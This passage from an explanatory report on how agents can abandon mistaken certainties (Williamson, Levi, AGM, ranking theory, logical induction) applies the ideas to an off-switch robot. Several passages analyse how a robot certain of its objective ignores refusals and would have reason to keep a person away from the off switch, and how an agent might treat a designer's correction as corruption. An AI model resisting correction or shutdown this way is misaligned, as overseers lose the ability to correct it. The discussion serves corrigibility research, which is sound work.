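3. Therefore p = p/2, and p must be zero. An infinitesimal greater than zero is not equal to half of itself.

A defender of Regularity has to reject step 2. They have some reason to, because "every later toss lands heads" is true in one more case than "every toss lands heads", namely tails followed by endless heads, so perhaps q is twice p. But suppose we start tossing a second, identical coin one second after the first. Its tosses happen at the same times as the first coin's later tosses, so it would seem to have the same probability q of always landing heads. Yet its tosses are also an endless fair series, just like the first coin's whole series, which has probability p of being all heads. The defender has to explain how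 a one-second delay could double the probability.

If Williamson is right, some possible outcomes have a probability of zero, and being certain that they won't happen is not always a mistake. Rescorla draws a similar lesson from exact measurements. Giving a claim a probability of one doesn't mean an agent has ruled out every alternative or that nothing could change its mind. Lewis's complaint about a "firm resolve" assumes that the ratio formula is the only way to update. Tang notes that the complaint fails for someone who takes conditional probabilities as basic.

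Still, the complaint holds for any evidence the agent gave a positive probability, and a human's refusal is usually evidence of this kind.

### A backup for Rob

Rob, the assistant in the off-switch game, was certain that booking an expensive hotel was worth 40 to Alice. If Rob is also certain that Alice never makes mistakes, the ratio formula doesn't determine what Rob should conclude from a refusal. Lexicographic probabilities fill this gap. Blume and colleagues do not discuss robots or off switches, so the following application of their rule is original to this report.

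Suppose Rob's designers give it a backup distribution in which the booking is equally likely to be worth 40 or −40, and in which Alice still never makes mistakes. In Rob's main distribution, the booking is certain to be good, so the probability that Alice refuses is zero. When she does refuse, Rob discards that distribution and uses the backup. There, Alice refuses only if the booking is harmful, so Rob concludes that it is worth −40 and doesn't book.

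The backup also gives Rob a reason to ask Alice in the first place. Under the main distribution, booking at once and deferring are both worth exactly 40. The backup breaks the tie in favor of deferring, because under it booking at once is worth 0 on average and deferring is worth 0.5 × 40 = 20. But the backup only matters when there is a tie. If waiting for Alice reduced the payoff by 0.01, deferring would be worth 39.99 under the main distribution, and Rob would book at once.

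Suppose instead that Rob thinks Alice wrongly refuses one good proposal in a million. Her refusal has a positive probability in Rob's main distribution, so Rob keeps that distribution. Rob concludes that this was the one time in a million and still thinks the booking is worth 40. Under the backup, the booking is now probably or certainly harmful, but Rob would use the backup only to break a tie, and 40 and 0 are not tied.

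| How often Rob thinks Alice wrongly refuses | Value of booking at once | Value of deferring | What Rob concludes if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 40 | 40, and the backup favours it | The booking is harmful |
| Once in a million | 40 | 39.99996 | Alice made a mistake |

Further refusals would make no difference. Using infinitesimals doesn't help, since each refusal multiplies an infinitesimal doubt by at most a million.

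Rob can also stay certain by explaining the refusal without a mistake by Alice. It might have misheard her, the switch might be faulty, or a child might have pressed it. If Rob gives a positive probability to any explanation of the refusal on which the booking is still worth 40, it keeps its main distribution. The backup therefore works only if Rob is certain that no such explanation is true, and nobody could reasonably be certain of that about a real person and machine. If Rob believes Alice's error rate is one in a million instead of zero, its beliefs are slightly more realistic, but she can no longer correct it by refusing.

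The backup must also have the right content, because it can leave out the truth just as the main distribution can. John's figure of 1/742 comes from a time when he was still unsure of the result. If Rob has been certain since it was built, it has no earlier credences for Rigidity to preserve, so its designers have to write the backup themselves. Suppose they write one in which the booking is always worth 40 and Alice refuses half of all good proposals. After an "impossible" refusal, Rob will turn to this backup and conclude that the booking is worth 40, whatever its true value.

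John avoided Rob's problem because his second reading made him certain that the result was negative. Suppose he had thought there was a one in a thousand chance that he would misread a positive report as negative, and the second reading had made him certain only that the report looked negative to him. He would have stayed certain that the result was positive and concluded that he had misread the report the second time. Rescorla's method can be used to work out what John should believe about the disease once he has changed his mind about the result, but not why he trusts the second reading over the first.

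Designers could make Rob more like John by having the off switch directly set its credence in "the booking is harmful" to 1. Rob could then use its stored conditional probabilities to update its other beliefs. But the correction would come from the designers rather than from Rob's reasoning about the evidence, much as in Carey's hard-coded shutdown. Before anyone presses the switch, Rob is certain that the booking is worth 40, so it expects that pressing the switch would give it a false belief and leave Alice worse off by 40. If Rob thinks there is any chance that Alice will press the switch, it has a reason to keep her away from it.

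## A ball that is never drawn: giving up a certainty without conditionalising

Rob stays certain after a refusal because it had given the refusal a positive probability. Most evidence against a certainty also had a positive probability beforehand, including some that nearly anyone would find overwhelming. Williamson (2002) gives an example in *Knowledge and Its Limits*. You put one red ball and one black ball into an empty bag and watch them go in. You then draw a ball and put it back, 10,000 times. Every ball you draw is red.

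The probability of this run is 2^−10,000, or about 10^−3010, if the bag holds one ball of each colour, and 1 if both balls are red. An observer with a one-in-a-million doubt about the black ball would therefore reach even odds after 20 red draws, and one whose doubt was one in 10^100 would do so after 333. But an observer who starts out certain that a black ball went in will still be certain after conditionalising on all 10,000 draws. Kolmogorov's rule, which helped John with his medical test, agrees with the ratio formula here because the run had a positive probability.

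### Should you still be certain?

Williamson thinks you need not stay certain that a black ball went in. At the start you know that one did, because you saw it. After a run of draws in which it never appears, you will suspect that you were confused about the colours, or that a trick of the light made the ball look black, so you no longer know that one went in. Williamson holds that a person's evidence is exactly what they know. The belief is therefore no longer part of your evidence, and its probability can fall.

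His rule uses a fixed function P, which measures how plausible claims are before any investigation:

your probability for H now = P(H given everything you know now).

The rule gives anything you know a probability of one. If you only ever gain knowledge, it gives the same results as conditionalisation, as Williamson confirms in *Knowledge-First Inferential Evidence*. It gives different results when you lose knowledge.

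Suppose that, according to P, a ball that looks black has a one-in-a-million chance of being red. After the run, you know that the ball looked black and that every draw was red, but you don't know that a black ball went in. The run is about 10^3010 times more likely if both balls are red than if one is black, so the probability that a black ball went in is about 10^−3004.

In Williamson's example, the black ball was in the bag all along, and it was only by chance that you never drew it. You reasoned well but gave up a true belief that it was there. Williamson accepts this result because one truth can cast doubt on another.

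Rescorla defends the ordinary Bayesian answer. If you are certain that you put a black ball in the bag, an unlikely run of red balls is no reason to give up that certainty, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Perhaps you should never have become certain, but that is a separate objection. Rescorla also distinguishes between whether you put a black ball in the bag and whether it is still there. If you had allowed a one-in-a-million chance that the ball would slip out through a hole before the first draw, you should now be almost sure that it did. You would then expect more red balls, as anyone would, while remaining certain about what you put in.

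This disagreement is partly about what a probability of one means. Rescorla takes it to be the highest possible degree of confidence. Williamson points out that someone with that much confidence should accept a bet that pays a penny if they are right and has them tortured to death if they are wrong. Hardly anyone would take this bet on the colour of a ball. Anyone who refuses it has some doubt, which 10,000 red draws would increase by ordinary conditionalisation. Williamson's probabilities measure support from evidence, so they can reach one without this extreme confidence. A machine that stores a credence of exactly 1 and calculates with it is certain in Rescorla's sense.

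To give such a machine Williamson's rule instead, a designer would have to write a test for whether the machine still knows something. The rule does not specify how many red draws it takes for you to stop knowing that a black ball went in. As long as you know it, P(black ball given black ball and run) is 1, however long the run. You have to lose that knowledge before the rule can give you a new probability. You also can't always tell whether you still know something. Williamson replies that people can follow the instruction "add salt when the water boils" even though they sometimes misjudge whether water is boiling. That is a fair defence of the rule as a standard for people, but it does not give a programmer the test the machine needs.

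The rule also treats mistaken certainties differently from true ones. Nobody can know something false, so a robot that is certain of a wrong objective never had that objective as evidence. By Williamson's standard, the robot was overconfident from the beginning, but the standard doesn't ensure that the robot will detect this.

Giving up certainties can also cost money. In another of Williamson's examples, you see a coin land heads and know you will forget the result by morning. Tonight you accept a bet that wins £1 on heads and loses £10 on tails. Tomorrow, when heads and tails seem equally likely, you accept a second bet that loses £5 on heads and wins £6 on tails. Together the bets lose £4 either way. Williamson answers that forgetting is unfortunate rather than irrational, and that refusing the first bet would mean turning down a sure £1. A bookmaker could also exploit a plan to drop your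 certainty after 10,000 red draws, but the run is so unlikely that the guaranteed loss would be tiny.

### Jeffrey's advice

Jeffrey's rule, which the first section applied to a cloth in poor light, lets evidence be uncertain. In its general form, an experience changes your credences in a set of possibilities E₁, …, Eₙ, exactly one of which is true. Your new credence in any claim X is then

new P(X) = Σᵢ new P(Eᵢ) × old P(X given Eᵢ).

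The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* adds the condition that every Eᵢ had a credence above zero before the change. The rule then preserves certainties for the same reason as with two colours. If you were certain of H, every old P(H given Eᵢ) is 1, so their weighted average is also 1.

Suppose you made the draws in dim light and are only 90% sure that all of them were red. You are still certain that a black ball went in. You also can't lower that credence directly by applying the rule to the two possibilities "a black ball went in" and "no black ball went in", because the second started with probability zero.

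Jeffrey mainly advises against becoming certain in the first place, when you look at the ball. If looking raises your probability only to 0.999999, conditionalising on the draws will lower it, and nobody has to decide when to retract a certainty.

Williamson objects that Jeffrey's rule doesn't determine how far an experience should move your credences. If you divide the possibilities finely enough, the rule lets you change from any credences to any others, provided you keep your old certainties. For example, a superstitious man who sees a black cat and becomes convinced that disaster is coming could be following the rule perfectly.

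Jeffrey's rule can make a belief unresponsive to one kind of evidence even when the belief isn't certain. Konek, in *The Art of Learning*, imagines that your left arm starts to tingle and you fear a heart attack. A stranger points out that you have been leaning on your elbow for an hour. Before the tingling, leaning on your elbow had no bearing on whether you would have a heart attack. Now it should reassure you, because it explains the tingling. But if you responded to the tingling by applying Jeffrey's rule to "heart attack" and "no heart attack", the stranger's remark can't change how likely you think a heart attack is.

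The bag shows why. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the lamp in the room makes red balls look black. Before you look, your credence that the second ball is black is 0.5 whether or not the lamp is faulty. Looking raises it to 0.999. Jeffrey's rule leaves the probability of a faulty lamp at 0.1 given either colour, so

P(black given faulty lamp) = (0.999 × 0.1) / (0.999 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 0.1) = 0.999.

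You learn that the lamp was faulty but remain exactly as confident as before. Red draws would still change your mind, but evidence that you misjudged what you saw would not. You could avoid this by treating the four combinations of ball colour and lamp condition as the possibilities, but you would have to think of the lamp before looking. Konek thinks nearly every experience creates new reasons for this kind of doubt, and proposes a different rule that relies on estimates of objective chances.

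### Keeping a diary

Conditionalising on "a black ball went in" sets the probability of every alternative to zero, which erases their relative probabilities. In *Three Ways to Give a Probability Assignment a Memory*, Skyrms describes how an agent could keep that information. It could store all its previous probabilities at each update, but an agent that had learned a lot would need enormous storage. It could instead leave a tiny probability on each rejected alternative. If these probabilities are ordinary numbers, the information soon gets lost among other small numbers. Infinitesimals would preserve it, but Skyrms calls the idea of building such a system a joke.

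The third method is to "keep a diary". The agent never changes its original prior. It lists everything it has learned and conditionalises the prior on the whole list whenever it needs a probability. It corrects an error by deleting the mistaken entry.

Suppose your prior gave the second ball an equal chance of being red or black, and your diary has two entries: "a black ball went in" and "10,000 draws, all red". With both entries, the probability that a black ball went in is 1. If you delete the first entry, that probability falls to about 10^−3010. The diary needn't list every draw, because the number of draws and the number of reds give the same result. Skyrms notes that statistical summaries like this make the method practical for many common problems.

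Only what this agent's prior makes certain is permanent. Rob's designers could delete "the booking is worth 40" if they had entered it in a diary, but if they built it into the prior, there is no entry to delete.

As Rescorla objected, something still has to tell the agent what to delete. A test for improbability isn't enough, because the agent also needs to know which of two conflicting entries to trust. Suppose it strikes out any entry that has a probability of less than one in a billion given the rest of the diary. Thirty red draws would then be enough to remove "a black ball went in". But given that entry, the run of 10,000 reds has a probability of 10^−3010, so the same test would remove the run as well.

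Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* surveys rules of this type, including Williamson's. These rules all set an agent's credences equal to a fixed "ur-prior" conditional on its current evidence. Authors disagree about whether the ur-prior is the agent's first credences, its standards for judging evidence, or any function that fits its credences over time.

The survey collects several problems that such rules might solve:

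- An agent makes a mistake in one update. Ordinary conditionalisation carries the mistake into the next update, while going back to the ur-prior removes it.
- Someone looking at an accurate clock is certain that it is 9:00, and a minute later should be certain that it is 9:01.
- A moving shadow makes someone certain that there is a person behind them. They turn round and see a tree swaying in the wind.
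- A scientist gives one theory a credence of 0.4 and another 0.6, then hears of a third that nobody had thought of. The first two credences add up to 1, so conditionalisation leaves nothing for the third.

Whether an ur-prior helps with the bag depends on what counts as evidence. On one account that Meacham considers, your evidence is the strongest claim of which you are certain. If you are certain that a black ball went in, this is part of your evidence, and the rule gives it a probability of one for as long as you are certain. The rule allows you to give up the certainty but never requires you to. On another account, from David Lewis, your evidence depends on what your experiences and memories rule out. They rule out a ball that didn't look black, but they may not rule out a red ball that looked black. If they don't, you should never have been certain that the ball was black, as Jeffrey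 advised.

Michael Titelbaum offers a rule for losing certainties in *Quitting Certainties* (2013). For any two times, your earlier credences, conditional on the certainties you gained in between, should equal your later credences, conditional on the certainties you lost in between. If you lost none, this is ordinary conditionalisation.

Between the moment before the draws and the moment after them, you gain the certainty "every draw was red" and lose "a black ball went in". The rule then says

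old P(X given run) = new P(X given black ball).

If X is "a black ball went in", both sides of the equation are 1, so it doesn't determine your new credence. But you can compare the time after the draws with the time before you looked at the balls, when you were certain of neither claim. You lost no certainties between those two times, so your new credence should be your original credence given the run. If you started at 0.5, that is about 10^−3010.

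This calculation assumes that you were certain after looking and stopped being certain after the draws. Titelbaum admits that the framework deals poorly with an agent that becomes certain because of some evidence and gives up that certainty on finding a reason to doubt the evidence. The model contains no record of how looking at the ball supported your belief, so it can't represent how the draws undermine that support. Like Skyrms's diary, it gives the beliefs you should have once the certainty is gone.

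### Levi: certain and still correctable

Isaac Levi argued in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980) that being certain is compatible with being open to correction. An agent's full beliefs determine what it treats as a serious possibility. If you fully believe that a black ball went in, you don't treat being wrong as a serious possibility, and you give it probability zero. But you may later have good reasons to stop believing it. Levi's agents have a standing policy that determines their probabilities given any set of full beliefs. When they give up a belief, they recalculate their probabilities from the smaller set, much as an agent with an ur-prior would.

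Levi called giving up a belief without adopting its negation "contraction". It needs a special justification because, as far as you can tell, the belief is true, so you would lose information by giving it up and would not avoid any error. Levi recognised two grounds for contraction.

The first reason to give up a certainty is that you have fallen into contradiction. Everyone has routines for acquiring beliefs, such as trusting their eyes or a reliable witness, and these sometimes produce a belief that conflicts with one they already hold. Suppose you are sure that nothing could have left or entered the bag, and then you open it and see two red balls. You now believe both that a black ball went in and that none did. Anything follows from a contradiction, so these beliefs are useless as a guide until you give something up. You might drop the old belief, the new observation or both, depending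 on how much valuable information you would lose each way and how far you trust the routine. Levi doesn't assume that you should keep the newest belief.

The second ground applies when your beliefs rule out a rival theory that would explain things well enough to be worth considering. You can't test the theory fairly while you are certain it is false, so you retreat to a position that is neutral between it and your current belief. The run of red draws gives you a reason of this kind. It is consistent with your belief in the black ball, but it would be an extraordinary coincidence if that belief were true, while "both balls were red" explains it completely. If you suspend judgement and start again from even odds, the draws make you nearly certain that both balls were red.

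The second ground is harder to accept than the first. An agent that sees no possibility of error expects the inquiry either to return it to where it started or to mislead it, so by Good's theorem it would place no value on the test. Levi replies that inquirers also want explanations, and that a sufficiently promising one can justify a temporary loss of information. But the agent must still judge for itself when a rival is promising enough.

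If Rob is certain of its objective, which values the booking at 40, and also certain that Alice never errs, her refusal contradicts its beliefs and it has to give something up. If Rob is still certain of its objective but thinks Alice occasionally errs, her refusal contradicts nothing. That leaves only the second ground, explaining her refusals, and Rob would have to care about this enough to delay a booking that it regards as certainly good.

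### The AGM postulates

*On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985), by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, sets out formal conditions for changing full beliefs. The theory is called AGM, after their initials. AGM represents an agent by the set K of its beliefs, which includes all their logical consequences. The agent can expand K by adding a claim A and whatever then follows, contract K to remove A, or revise K to accept A while staying consistent.

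| Postulate | For contraction by A | For revision by A |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The agent no longer believes A, unless A is a logical truth | The agent believes A |
| Inclusion | It gains no new beliefs | It gains nothing beyond what adding A would give it |
| Vacuity | If it didn't believe A, nothing changes | If A is consistent with K, it simply adds A |
| Further condition | Recovery: adding A back restores every old belief | Consistency: the result is consistent, unless A is itself a contradiction |

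The agent must also treat logically equivalent claims alike. The "Levi identity" connects revision to contraction. To revise by A, the agent first contracts by not-A and then adds A.

AGM handles the bag no better than conditionalisation does, even though only logical truths are permanent in AGM. A run of 10,000 red draws is logically consistent with the belief that a black ball went in, so by the vacuity postulate for revision, you add the run to your beliefs and keep the old one. The same holds for any evidence that is consistent with an agent's beliefs, however improbable that evidence is.

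You may also have believed outright that a black ball would turn up within 10,000 draws if one was in the bag. Together, this belief and your belief that a black ball went in and stayed there contradict the run, so you have to give up at least one of them. Which one you give up depends on your entrenchment ordering, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* describes as the order in which an agent is prepared to abandon its beliefs. If you trust your eyes more than your expectations about long runs, you keep the belief about the black ball and give up the one about 10,000 draws.

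The postulates constrain what the agent still believes after it contracts by A, but the decision to contract comes from outside the theory. In revision, the success postulate gives the newest claim priority over all the agent's other beliefs. An agent that revises by "both balls were red" will believe it even if the claim came from a liar. Whoever controls the agent's inputs can therefore corrupt any of its beliefs, except logical truths, as easily as correct them.

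Recovery is the most disputed postulate, and Levi rejected it. Suppose you believe that the black ball was chipped. If you give up the belief that a black ball went in, you must also give up the belief that it was chipped. Recovery requires that if you later learn only that some black ball went in, you again believe that it was chipped. That seems wrong if you gave up both beliefs because you had come to distrust everything you saw.

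### Beliefs with strengths

AGM doesn't determine how entrenched an agent's beliefs are after a revision, so it can't settle how the agent should respond to a second or third piece of evidence. Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory, set out at length in *The Laws of Belief* (2012), determines the new entrenchment by giving beliefs numerical strengths.

Each possibility has a rank, which measures how firmly the agent disbelieves it. A rank of 0 means that the agent doesn't disbelieve it, and at least one possibility always has rank 0. The strength of the agent's belief in a claim is the rank of the claim's negation. To take in a report, the agent adds the rank of the report given each hypothesis to that hypothesis's own rank. It then subtracts the lowest total from every total, so that the lowest is 0 again.

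Suppose you believe with strength 3 that a black ball went in. Two people who also watched tell you, independently, that both balls were red. Each report has strength 2, meaning it has rank 2 if a black ball went in and 0 if none did.

| | Rank of "black ball" | Rank of "no black ball" | What you believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 3 | Black ball, strength 3 |
| First report, before subtracting | 2 | 3 | |
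| First report, after subtracting 2 | 0 | 1 | Black ball, strength 1 |
| Second report, before subtracting | 2 | 1 | |
| Second report, after subtracting 1 | 1 | 0 | No black ball, strength 1 |

The first report weakens your belief and the second overturns it. If you had started with strength 4, both hypotheses would have ended at rank 0 and you would have suspended judgement. These changes follow from the strengths of the belief and the reports, so no one has to decide separately when to retract the belief.

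If the agent starts out believing "no black ball" with infinite strength, the reports have no effect, since infinity minus 2 is still infinity. If a report had infinite rank given a black ball, both totals would be infinite, and infinity minus infinity is undefined, just like zero divided by zero. In ranking theory, then, a belief of infinite strength is permanent, and a designer who wanted none of the agent's factual beliefs to be permanent would reserve infinite ranks for contradictions.

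Ranking theory also includes contraction. You can reduce the rank of "no black ball" from 3 to 0 and keep the relative ranks of the possibilities within it, which fully determines what you believe after suspending judgement. As in AGM, the instruction to contract comes from outside.

The theory handles the witnesses better than the draws. If a black ball is in the bag, a red draw is unsurprising and has rank 0. The ranks of independent draws add up, so 10,000 red draws also have rank 0. You could draw red balls forever without weakening a belief of strength 1. Each rank is like a large drop in probability, and a single draw only halves the probability of the run, which is too small a drop to raise the rank. If one rank stood for a factor of a thousand, the whole run should have a rank of about 1,003. To give it that rank, you would have to judge the run as a whole instead of adding up the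 ranks of the draws.

### Dempster–Shafer theory

Glenn Shafer's *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976), which builds on earlier work by Arthur Dempster, lets an agent leave some of its belief uncommitted. The agent divides a total "mass" of 1 among sets of possibilities. Mass on "black ball" alone supports that claim, while uncommitted mass goes on the set containing both "black ball" and "no black ball" and supports neither over the other.

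To combine two independent sources by Dempster's rule, you multiply each mass from one by each mass from the other and give the product to the possibilities their two sets share. If the sets share none, the sources conflict and you discard the product. Then you scale up the remaining masses so they add up to 1.

Suppose your eyes put 0.99 on "black ball" and leave 0.01 uncommitted. A witness puts 0.9 on "no black ball" and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. The products are:

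- 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, which you discard as conflict
- 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 for "black ball"
- 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 for "no black ball"
- 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 uncommitted

The last three add up to 0.109, and dividing by that total gives "black ball" a probability of 0.099/0.109, or about 0.91. After a second witness like the first, the two claims are equally probable, at just under 0.5 each. After a third, "no black ball" has a probability of about 0.91.

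If your eyes had put all the mass on "black ball", the first witness would leave two products, 0.9 for conflict and 0.1 for "black ball". You would discard the first and scale the second back up to 1. A thousand more witnesses like the first would make no difference. But if a witness put all their mass on "no black ball", you would discard everything and have nothing left to scale, so the rule would give no answer.

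Shafer allowed an agent to "discount" a source it doesn't fully trust by moving some of the source's mass to the uncommitted set. If you discount your eyes by 1%, their mass on "black ball" falls from 1 to 0.99, and three witnesses are again enough to change your mind. But applying Dempster's rule never triggers a discount, so someone has to decide to discount your eyes. You must also have kept a separate record of the evidence from your eyes, as in Skyrms's diary, because once you combine that evidence with the witnesses' reports, only a mass of 1 on "black ball" remains.

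## Logical induction: an agent that does not stay certain of what it cannot prove

An agent that uses logical induction recalculates its probabilities each day, so a probability of one can fall without anyone deciding to retract it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) develops this method for mathematical claims, which ordinary probability theory handles badly. Levi's agent, by contrast, needs grounds for giving up a certainty, and an agent with a diary needs to know which entry to delete.

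### Learning by thinking

Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of pi might give "it is a 7" a probability of 10%. The axioms of probability forbid this. If A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A, and every claim implies every mathematical truth. So if the digit is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2, and would learn nothing by calculating it. A real person does learn from the calculation, but observes nothing new about the world and so has no evidence to conditionalise on.

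The same problem comes up for programs that reason about each other. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses some that act on what they can prove within a fixed budget and treat every statement as either proved or not proved. The paper presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to statements that the programs can neither prove nor disprove within that budget.

### A market in sentences

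A logical inductor gives every sentence of a formal language a price between 0 and 1 and revises the prices daily. A price of 0.75 means the inductor assigns the sentence a 75% probability and will buy or sell, for 75 cents, a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. A slow "deductive process" proves theorems from a set of axioms and adds a few to a list each day.

The traders are computer programs that place orders based on the prices so far. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever and a trader bought one share a day. If the proof arrived on day 10, the trader would have risked at most $5 by then and would gain 50 cents a day from then on.

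Many sentences are never proved or disproved, so the definition also has to value shares that never pay out. It values a trader's holdings under every assignment of "true" and "false" to the sentences that is consistent with the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings never falls below some fixed amount under any of these assignments, while their highest possible value grows without limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to choose its orders for day n is at most polynomial in n.

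### Why the price of an unprovable sentence can't approach 1

Suppose the axioms don't prove a sentence S, but its price climbs towards 1 anyway. The price of not-S then falls towards 0, and a trader with $1 can take advantage by buying not-S.

1. The trader buys one share of not-S when the price drops below 50 cents, another when it drops below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on.
2. It spends less than 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = $1 in total, so it can never lose more than $1.
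3. The price keeps falling, so the trader can always make another purchase eventually.
4. The axioms never prove S, so some assignment that makes S false always fits the theorems. Under that assignment, each share is worth $1.
5. The trader's possible gain therefore has no limit. It exploits the market, so the market is not a logical inductor.

| Shares of not-S | Most the trader can have spent | Least it gains if S is false |
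|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 2 | $0.75 | $1.25 |
| 3 | $0.875 | $2.125 |
| 10 | $0.999 | $9.001 |

The trader may never collect any of this money, and S may even be true. The definition still counts the gain because the deductive process will never prove anything that rules it out.

Garrabrant and colleagues sketch the corresponding argument for a price that falls towards 0. Their full proof needs a slightly different trader, because they require orders to change continuously with prices. Without that requirement, there might be no workable prices. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it otherwise would profit at any price. If the trader has to change gradually from buying to selling, it does neither at some price in between.

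### What the theorem covers

The non-dogmatism theorem concerns the limiting price P∞(φ), which is the value that the price of a sentence φ approaches as the days go on. For a logical inductor over a consistent set of axioms Γ:

- if Γ does not prove φ, then P∞(φ) < 1;
- if Γ does not disprove φ, then P∞(φ) > 0.

The price of every sentence converges to a limit, because if a price kept swinging below 40 cents and above 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The price goes to 1 if Γ proves the sentence and to 0 if Γ disproves it.

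Here "unprovable" means that no proof from the axioms exists. One example is the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent", where Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. By Gödel's theorem, these axioms can't prove their own consistency if they are in fact consistent. A logical inductor that relies on them comes to expect no contradiction within any given length of proof, but it never approaches certainty that there is none at all. This is a drawback of non-dogmatism, because people may want an agent to become certain of a true generalisation after checking enough instances. No computable method can do this while also being non-dogmatic and even weakly coherent.

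### A price of exactly 1 on one day

The theorem does not restrict the price on any particular day. The definition allows prices of exactly 0 and 1, and the inductor that Garrabrant and colleagues construct gives all but finitely many sentences a price of 0 on any given day. Those sentences include theorems whose prices will later rise towards 1. These zeros are more like missing prices than judgements that the sentences are false, since a sentence and its negation can both have a price of 0.

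A logical inductor can also be badly wrong about sentences it has considered. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if you change its prices on finitely many days, for example by setting every price to 0 on day 23. An inductor might on one day give a price of 1 to the false claim that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the other four, but the price would later come down.

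So an agent can move away from a probability of exactly one, which conditionalisation on evidence of positive probability never allows. But the same result gives only a weak guarantee to anyone who must rely on the agent at a particular time. A logical inductor's prices could be nonsense for the first million days, and their later improvement would not protect a robot that acted on them on day 23.

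### How the prices move

The construction shows why a price of 0 or 1 can still change. On day n, the algorithm takes the first n traders from a list of all efficient traders, gives each one limited budgets, and combines their orders, with less weight for traders further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars that day, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The combined trader's total gain therefore stays below $1. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so no trader on the list can.

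Yesterday's prices affect what the traders do and how much they can spend. But the algorithm doesn't compute today's prices by multiplying yesterday's by a likelihood, as Bayesian updating does, so a price can rise from 0.

Computation alone can move prices. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but each run takes much longer than the last and the axioms can't prove the general rule. After enough runs, a logical inductor gives a price near 1 to "the nth output is 0, 1 or 2" by day n, even if the nth run won't finish for centuries. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures before anyone had proved them.

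New observations can move prices too. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that some sentences could describe the pixels of a webcam image, with the deductive process supplying what the camera recorded. An inductor can also condition on a sentence, and its conditional prices form a logical inductor for the axioms plus that sentence. If the sentence has a price of 0 on some day, every claim gets a conditional price of 1 that day by convention, including claims that contradict each other. If the sentence is consistent with the axioms, this happens on only finitely many days, because the sentence's limiting price is above 0. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the work, gives this as a benefit of non-dogmatism, since conditioning dogmatic beliefs can cause problems.

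Logical induction does not help with mistaken evidence, though, because the deductive process can add to its list but never delete anything. If John, who misread his medical test, had entered "the result is positive" on such a list, the price of that sentence would have gone to 1. Entering "the result is negative" after the second reading would have made the list contradict itself. No assignment of "true" and "false" would then fit the list, so no trader could count as exploiting the market, and any prices would satisfy the definition. John could avoid this by entering only "the report looked positive to me", but he would have to think of that before the first reading.

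### Must a rational agent update by Bayes' theorem?

Abram Demski, whose earlier work Garrabrant and colleagues built on, argued in 2020 that rational changes of belief need not be Bayesian updates. The usual account assumes that an agent learns only by observing something and becoming certain of it. An agent that also learns by thinking will sometimes be able to say only that it thought more and changed its mind. Demski holds that such an agent should avoid changes that others could exploit, but otherwise has a lot of freedom in how it revises its beliefs. Jeffrey had reached a similar view, radical probabilism, without considering mathematical uncertainty. He considered his rule for uncertain evidence only one acceptable way to update.

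The usual betting argument for conditionalisation needs a bookmaker who knows how the agent plans to respond to the evidence. Demski allows the bookmaker to know the agent's present beliefs but not its future ones. For mathematical questions, where a powerful enough computer could work out the future beliefs, Demski uses the test from logical induction instead. Demski also points out that a Bayesian agent's usual learning guarantees require its prior to include the truth, or something close to it, while a logical inductor's guarantees do not.

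Critics objected that any change of belief can count as a Bayesian update if the agent treats the cause of the change as evidence. Demski largely agrees, but replies that someone then has to choose the likelihoods to fit the new beliefs, so Bayes' theorem describes the change without determining it. However, no Bayesian update can raise a probability from zero to a positive number, and an agent has to make that change whenever it gives up a certainty.

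Another objection was that, given enough computing power, Bayesian updating produces the best predictions an agent can make. Demski answers that this holds only if all evidence is certain and the prior is good enough. Critics also thought that an AI system must take its inputs as given at some point, so that it can doubt its camera's accuracy but not what data the camera sent. Demski would like to do without inputs that can't be doubted, but hasn't seen anyone, including Jeffrey, show how. A practising statistician complained that the theory has no usable rule to replace Bayes' theorem. The closest is the logical inductor's daily search for prices, which is far too slow to use.

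For an agent that is certain of a wrong objective, the hardest question is how to tell good changes of mind from bad ones. Demski argues that a rational agent trusts the results of a good reasoning process, not whatever it happens to believe next, but admits that this doesn't follow from the formal theory. An agent that is free to give up a certainty may also keep it. A logical inductor does come to trust its own future prices, so if it learns that it will later consider a sentence more than 95% likely, it should already consider the sentence about that likely. But Demski notes that it trusts the mathematically defined procedure, not the computer running it, which a cosmic ray could corrupt. It might well regard a designer's correction as corruption too.

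### No timetable for corrections

There is also no general way to compute when a logical inductor will have corrected an error. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by contradiction. If a program could compute, for each provable sentence and each margin ε, a day after which the price stays above 1 − ε, you could find out whether any sentence is provable by running two searches at once. One looks for a proof. The other looks for a price at or below 1 − ε after the computed day, trying smaller and smaller values of ε. The first search succeeds if the sentence is provable. Otherwise, non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide provability for every sentence, at least when the axioms are strong enough to describe computer programs, so the days can't be computed either.

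The same argument works for prices near 0. If an inductor starts out certain of a statement that its axioms disprove, the statement's price will go to 0, but there is no general way to calculate how long that will take.

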